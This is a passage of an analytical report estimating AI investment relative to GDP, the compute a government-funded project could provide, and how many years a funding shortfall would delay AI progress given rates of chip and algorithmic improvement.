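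EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives his latest figures for railways and telecoms, and Parekh gives one for electrification. Some of these figures differ a lot from those in the March draft.

| Investment boom in the United States | Average share of GDP per year, latest figure | In the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure (scenario for 2025 to 2032) | 3.63% | 2.8% |
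| Railways | 2.24% (1870 to 1890) | 2.4% (1865 to 1890) |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1.10% (1996 to 2003) | 0.8% (1996 to 2003) |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905 to 1925) |
| Interstate highways | not given | 1.6% (1956 to 1973) |

Parekh's chart labels the latest figures as peaks, but those for railways, telecoms and AI match Van Nieuwerburgh's averages, so the electrification figure is probably an average too. Investment in the busiest years must have been higher.

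The comparison with railways probably exaggerates the size of the AI boom. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that he compiled the historical figures in different ways, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and carriages. The AI figure includes chips, and without computing equipment it would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure.

Most of the spending in the AI boom is also still a forecast. TS Lombard, an economic research firm, estimated that AI and data centres would take about 2% of American GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*), slightly less than railways took in an average year. If the share was about 1.3% in 2025, it would have to average about 4.3% over the remaining six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, and companies have not yet raised most of that money.

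Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP applies to the final training run of a single project, so none of these percentages can be compared with it. Many competing companies own AI infrastructure, and they use it to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models. It lasts for years, while a training run occupies part of it for a few months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a frontier run costs about $500 million, or 0.0016% of American GDP. Total investment in 2026 was more than a thousand times that. Companies could double their investment without anyone training a larger model. Even if investment stopped, a single developer with access to all the existing chips could train a far larger one.

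### What a government could pay for

A government can get around the limits on private lending by guaranteeing loans. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* recounts that an OpenAI executive once suggested a federal guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", but the company backed away from the idea after criticism. The federal government has helped finance private infrastructure before, when it gave companies land and long-term loans to build the transcontinental railway.

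A government guarantee would work much like Meta's contract with CoreWeave, because lenders would rely on the government rather than the borrower for repayment. It would cost the government little at first, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the revenue never came. If the revenue was only late, the government could wait for it much longer than a bank could.

The government could also build the computing capacity itself. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, assuming it also took over private companies' AI hardware. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP in a year and the Apollo programme about 0.8%. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be $122 billion and $244 billion.

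The calculation for a project on Apollo's scale has four steps:

- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
- A dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, so the total is equivalent to $779 billion of hardware at first-year prices.
- Each of those dollars buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, which comes to 1.7 × 10^22 for the whole project.
- The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and a less precise number format doubles their output.

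The result is a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the run would be half that size. Epoch AI also added up all the Nvidia chips that American companies were likely to own by then. Together, these chips would be equivalent to 27 million H100s and could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The headline estimate lies between 1.2 × 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP and is about 400 times the compute of Grok 4.

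Three years of this programme would cost $732 billion, but the training run would use up only a small part of the hardware's value. If the chips last four years, 100 days of use costs about $40 billion. The government could use the chips for other purposes for the rest of the four years.

Epoch AI did not expect electricity to be an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could require suppliers to fill its orders first.

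The money might not increase the total amount of hardware. Epoch AI projected that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, almost the same as the Apollo-scale budget. Government spending on top of that would roughly double the demand for chips, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it had left out the effect on prices. It also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before training such a large model safely.

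Most of the benefit may therefore come from putting the chips under one organisation's control. Epoch AI estimated that pooling existing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of progress at the usual rate. A government could do this without much new construction, though it would have to compensate the owners or take their chips by law.

The 2027 date assumed a 2025 start. If the same three-year programme began in 2027, cheaper chips would increase the training run from 1.2 × 10^29 to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but the run would take place at the end of 2029. Epoch AI had earlier considered whether private developers could keep increasing their training runs fourfold a year and reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. At that pace, they would be less than a year behind the government project. The project would make a much larger difference if private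 developers ran out of money and fell behind that pace.

In that case, the government might prefer to keep the private companies going, but that would be expensive. An Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion would replace only about 40% of what AI companies borrowed in the first eleven months of 2026. It would also add about 12% to the federal deficit, when more than 60% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, according to a University of Pennsylvania poll that Parekh cites.

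## How many years a shortage of money would add

If investors stopped increasing their yearly funding of AI developers, how long AI was delayed would depend mainly on how much algorithmic progress continued without bigger budgets.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would reach certain milestones if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly. They took OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that the compute a dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

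The milestones are METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a success rate of 50% or 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same pace.

In the model that Whitfill and colleagues built, a 1% increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In the long run,

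growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute,

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so its algorithms improve almost as fast as its experimental compute grows. If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of the compute, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, so would the time horizon.

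| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if extra compute helps less and less | 50% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after 2028. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone otherwise due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

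To test the link between compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share the same methods but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The trend flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, so the last row of the table allows for diminishing returns. These results support the forecast only weakly, because they cover just two model families and do not test whether progress in algorithms depends on experiments.

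Time horizons have since grown much faster than the forecast assumed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024 a time horizon of 39 minutes. On the old trend, models would reach a one-month horizon (about 166 working hours) 4.8 years later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. That is at least 4.6 doublings in 16 months, or at least one every three and a half months.

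At that pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon around spring 2027, before the assumed slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay it. This extrapolation is shaky because 16 hours is close to the longest horizon that METR's tasks can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

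### How far algorithms can replace compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of AI's progress would remain if training runs stopped growing. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. The best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

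To separate algorithms from compute, they described a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of its algorithms. They found k by comparing Llama models of different sizes that used the same methods, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b had risen by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability had therefore fallen by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. With training compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the actual rate.

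The estimate is very uncertain because k differed between the three Llama generations they used, and the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to 50-fold a year. Other measurements mostly give lower rates:

- Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This was the main evidence for Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress.
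- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold, or about 44-fold together if the two gains multiply.
- Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

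| Estimate | What the efficiency gain applies to | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Easy language benchmarks, small models | 1.9-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Predicting text as well as GPT-2 | 2.5-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold (1 to 50) |

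The two highest estimates include the gains from training a model further after it has learned to predict text, while the other estimates for language models leave them out. Much of the recent progress came from this further training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, raised OpenAI's o3 to 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5, which cost about $400 million to train, predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137.

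Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributes most of the progress to algorithms. His paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes figures on how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023. According to Radar Digital, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

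backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure also covers reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a reader there, points out that the word "most" leaves open whether the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million at $2.50 an hour for an H100, the rental price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so a run of that size would take less than 0.2% of a year's spending. Carey and others compared the cost of one training run with the most that a company could spend on it. For a company like Anthropic, a 10^26 FLOP run now costs far less than that limit.

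### Why less money would also slow the algorithms

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic spent up to $9.7 billion on developing future models in the first half of 2026, including researchers' pay. That much would pay for nearly 140 training runs at $70 million each. A shortage of money would therefore affect the search for better methods long before it prevented anyone from paying for a final training run.

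The sixfold rate comes from years when developers were rapidly increasing their research budgets. It suggests what would happen if one developer stopped enlarging its training runs while research everywhere continued as before, but not how fast algorithms would improve if the whole industry ran short of money. Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew together, so we cannot determine from the historical data how much each contributed. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone.

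A shortage of money at one company should therefore do less harm than a shortage everywhere. Patel and Han could train their models using methods and data that other people had published. A developer with little money can do the same, but it has to wait for others to publish, and the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret.

Some algorithmic improvements may also help only in large training runs. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. They thought the saving might grow faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, developers who stopped enlarging their runs would miss part of the measured progress, even if research did not slow.

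A shortage of money could also slow improvements in training data, because companies would buy less material written by human experts. But the public data that Patel and Han used improved mainly because people collected more web pages and filtered them better, which is fairly cheap.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make progress less dependent on money, since a company would need to hire fewer people. The 2025 paper on time horizons predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this had begun. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its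 models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. The speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold if models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks, which matters most here.

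Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to look at. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. Counting this extra compute brings AI's own share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

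pace of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. With research compute fixed, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace, but doubling both would be enough. A company that kept all its researchers but lost nine tenths of its research compute would continue at about 35% of its former pace.

This formula assumes that a company can always make up for missing compute with enough labour. That may stop being true when AI labour becomes plentiful. A thousand AI researchers can propose experiments far faster than a company can run them, and if many of those experiments need large training runs, more ideas add little. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a possible bottleneck and note that algorithmic progress has so far coincided with growth in compute. If the bottleneck is real, automation would make progress more dependent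 on money, because compute would be the only input still in short supply.

AIs that do research also need compute, but the price of running a given model is falling, so a fixed budget buys more AI labour every year. How much that shortens a delay depends on whether AI can also learn to choose better experiments and run fewer of them. Whitfill and colleagues excluded from their forecast the possibility that AI labour alone could keep accelerating progress, and said the forecast holds only until that happens.

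### A tenfold shortfall

The waiting-time formula from the beginning of the report turns these positions into years. Suppose a project costs ten times the largest available budget, and budgets stop growing. The shortfall shrinks only because chips and algorithms improve. For chips, the calculation uses the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30 and that of 1.49 is 0.40, so

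t = 2.30 ÷ (0.40 + ln a),

where a is the yearly improvement in algorithms.

If algorithmic progress continues at the measured sixfold rate, ln a is 1.79 and the wait is 2.30 ÷ 2.19, or 1.1 years.

If algorithmic progress slows along with spending, a must be lower. Algorithms improved sixfold a year while the compute of frontier models grew about fivefold. With flat budgets, compute grows only by the 49% a year that better chips provide. In logarithms, its growth falls from 1.61 to 0.40, about a quarter of the former rate. If algorithmic progress falls in proportion, ln a is 0.44 and algorithms improve by about 56% a year. The wait is then 2.30 ÷ 0.84, or 2.7 years. Whitfill and colleagues cite a ratio of 0.95 between algorithmic progress and compute growth, also in logarithms, which gives 3.0 years.

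If algorithms stop improving, ln a is zero and the wait is 2.30 ÷ 0.40, or 5.8 years.

The same calculation works for budgets that grow or shrink. The results illustrate how the assumptions interact and are not forecasts for any particular system.

| Largest budget | Algorithms keep improving sixfold a year | Algorithms slow along with compute | Algorithms stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.4-fold a year | 0.8 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
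| Stays the same | 1.1 years | 2.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Shrinks by 20% a year | 1.2 years | 6.2 years | 13 years |

The assumption about algorithms changes the answer most. With flat budgets, it changes the wait more than fivefold, while doubling the shortfall from tenfold to twentyfold lengthens every wait by only 30%. The measured rate of progress matters less than whether that progress would continue during a shortage. Replacing the sixfold rate with the lowest in the earlier table, 1.7-fold, raises the first case to 2.5 years and the second to 4.3.

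Changes in the budget have little effect on the wait if algorithms keep improving regardless, but a large effect if they don't. In the middle column, a budget that shrinks by 20% a year more than doubles the wait, because it leaves less compute for the project and for the experiments that would make it cheaper. Slower progress in chips lengthens the wait for the same reason. If chips improved by only 27% a year, the middle case with a flat budget would take 4.6 years instead of 2.7.

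The middle case seems most reasonable for a shortage that affects the whole industry. The first case suits a single company that can use its richer competitors' discoveries. Algorithms kept improving in every period researchers measured, so the third case is best seen as an upper limit, though Cotra expected the gains to run out eventually.

AI labour could move the middle case in either direction. Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which research labour has about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute has one third. With a flat budget and no growth in labour, the wait in that version is 4.4 years. It falls to 2.4 years if AI doubles the effective amount of labour every year, and to 1.2 years if labour grows tenfold a year. A company that cannot afford more staff would therefore gain a lot from automated researchers, as long as it had enough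 compute to test their ideas.

A shortage of money delays more distant goals for longer. Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times as much compute as anyone can afford with today's methods. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms kept improving sixfold, developers would reach it in two years. With flat budgets, it would take 3.2 years if algorithms kept improving at the same rate and 8.2 years if their improvement slowed along with compute growth. The shortage would add one to six years, close to the range of delays that Whitfill and colleagues found.

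A financial crisis would delay AI much less if investors soon came back. If budgets fell to a tenth of their former level and then resumed their old growth, compute would stay at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. At the rates above, developers would reach any given level of compute about eight months later. They would also run fewer experiments, which would eventually leave algorithms about ninefold behind and bring the total delay to about 16 months.
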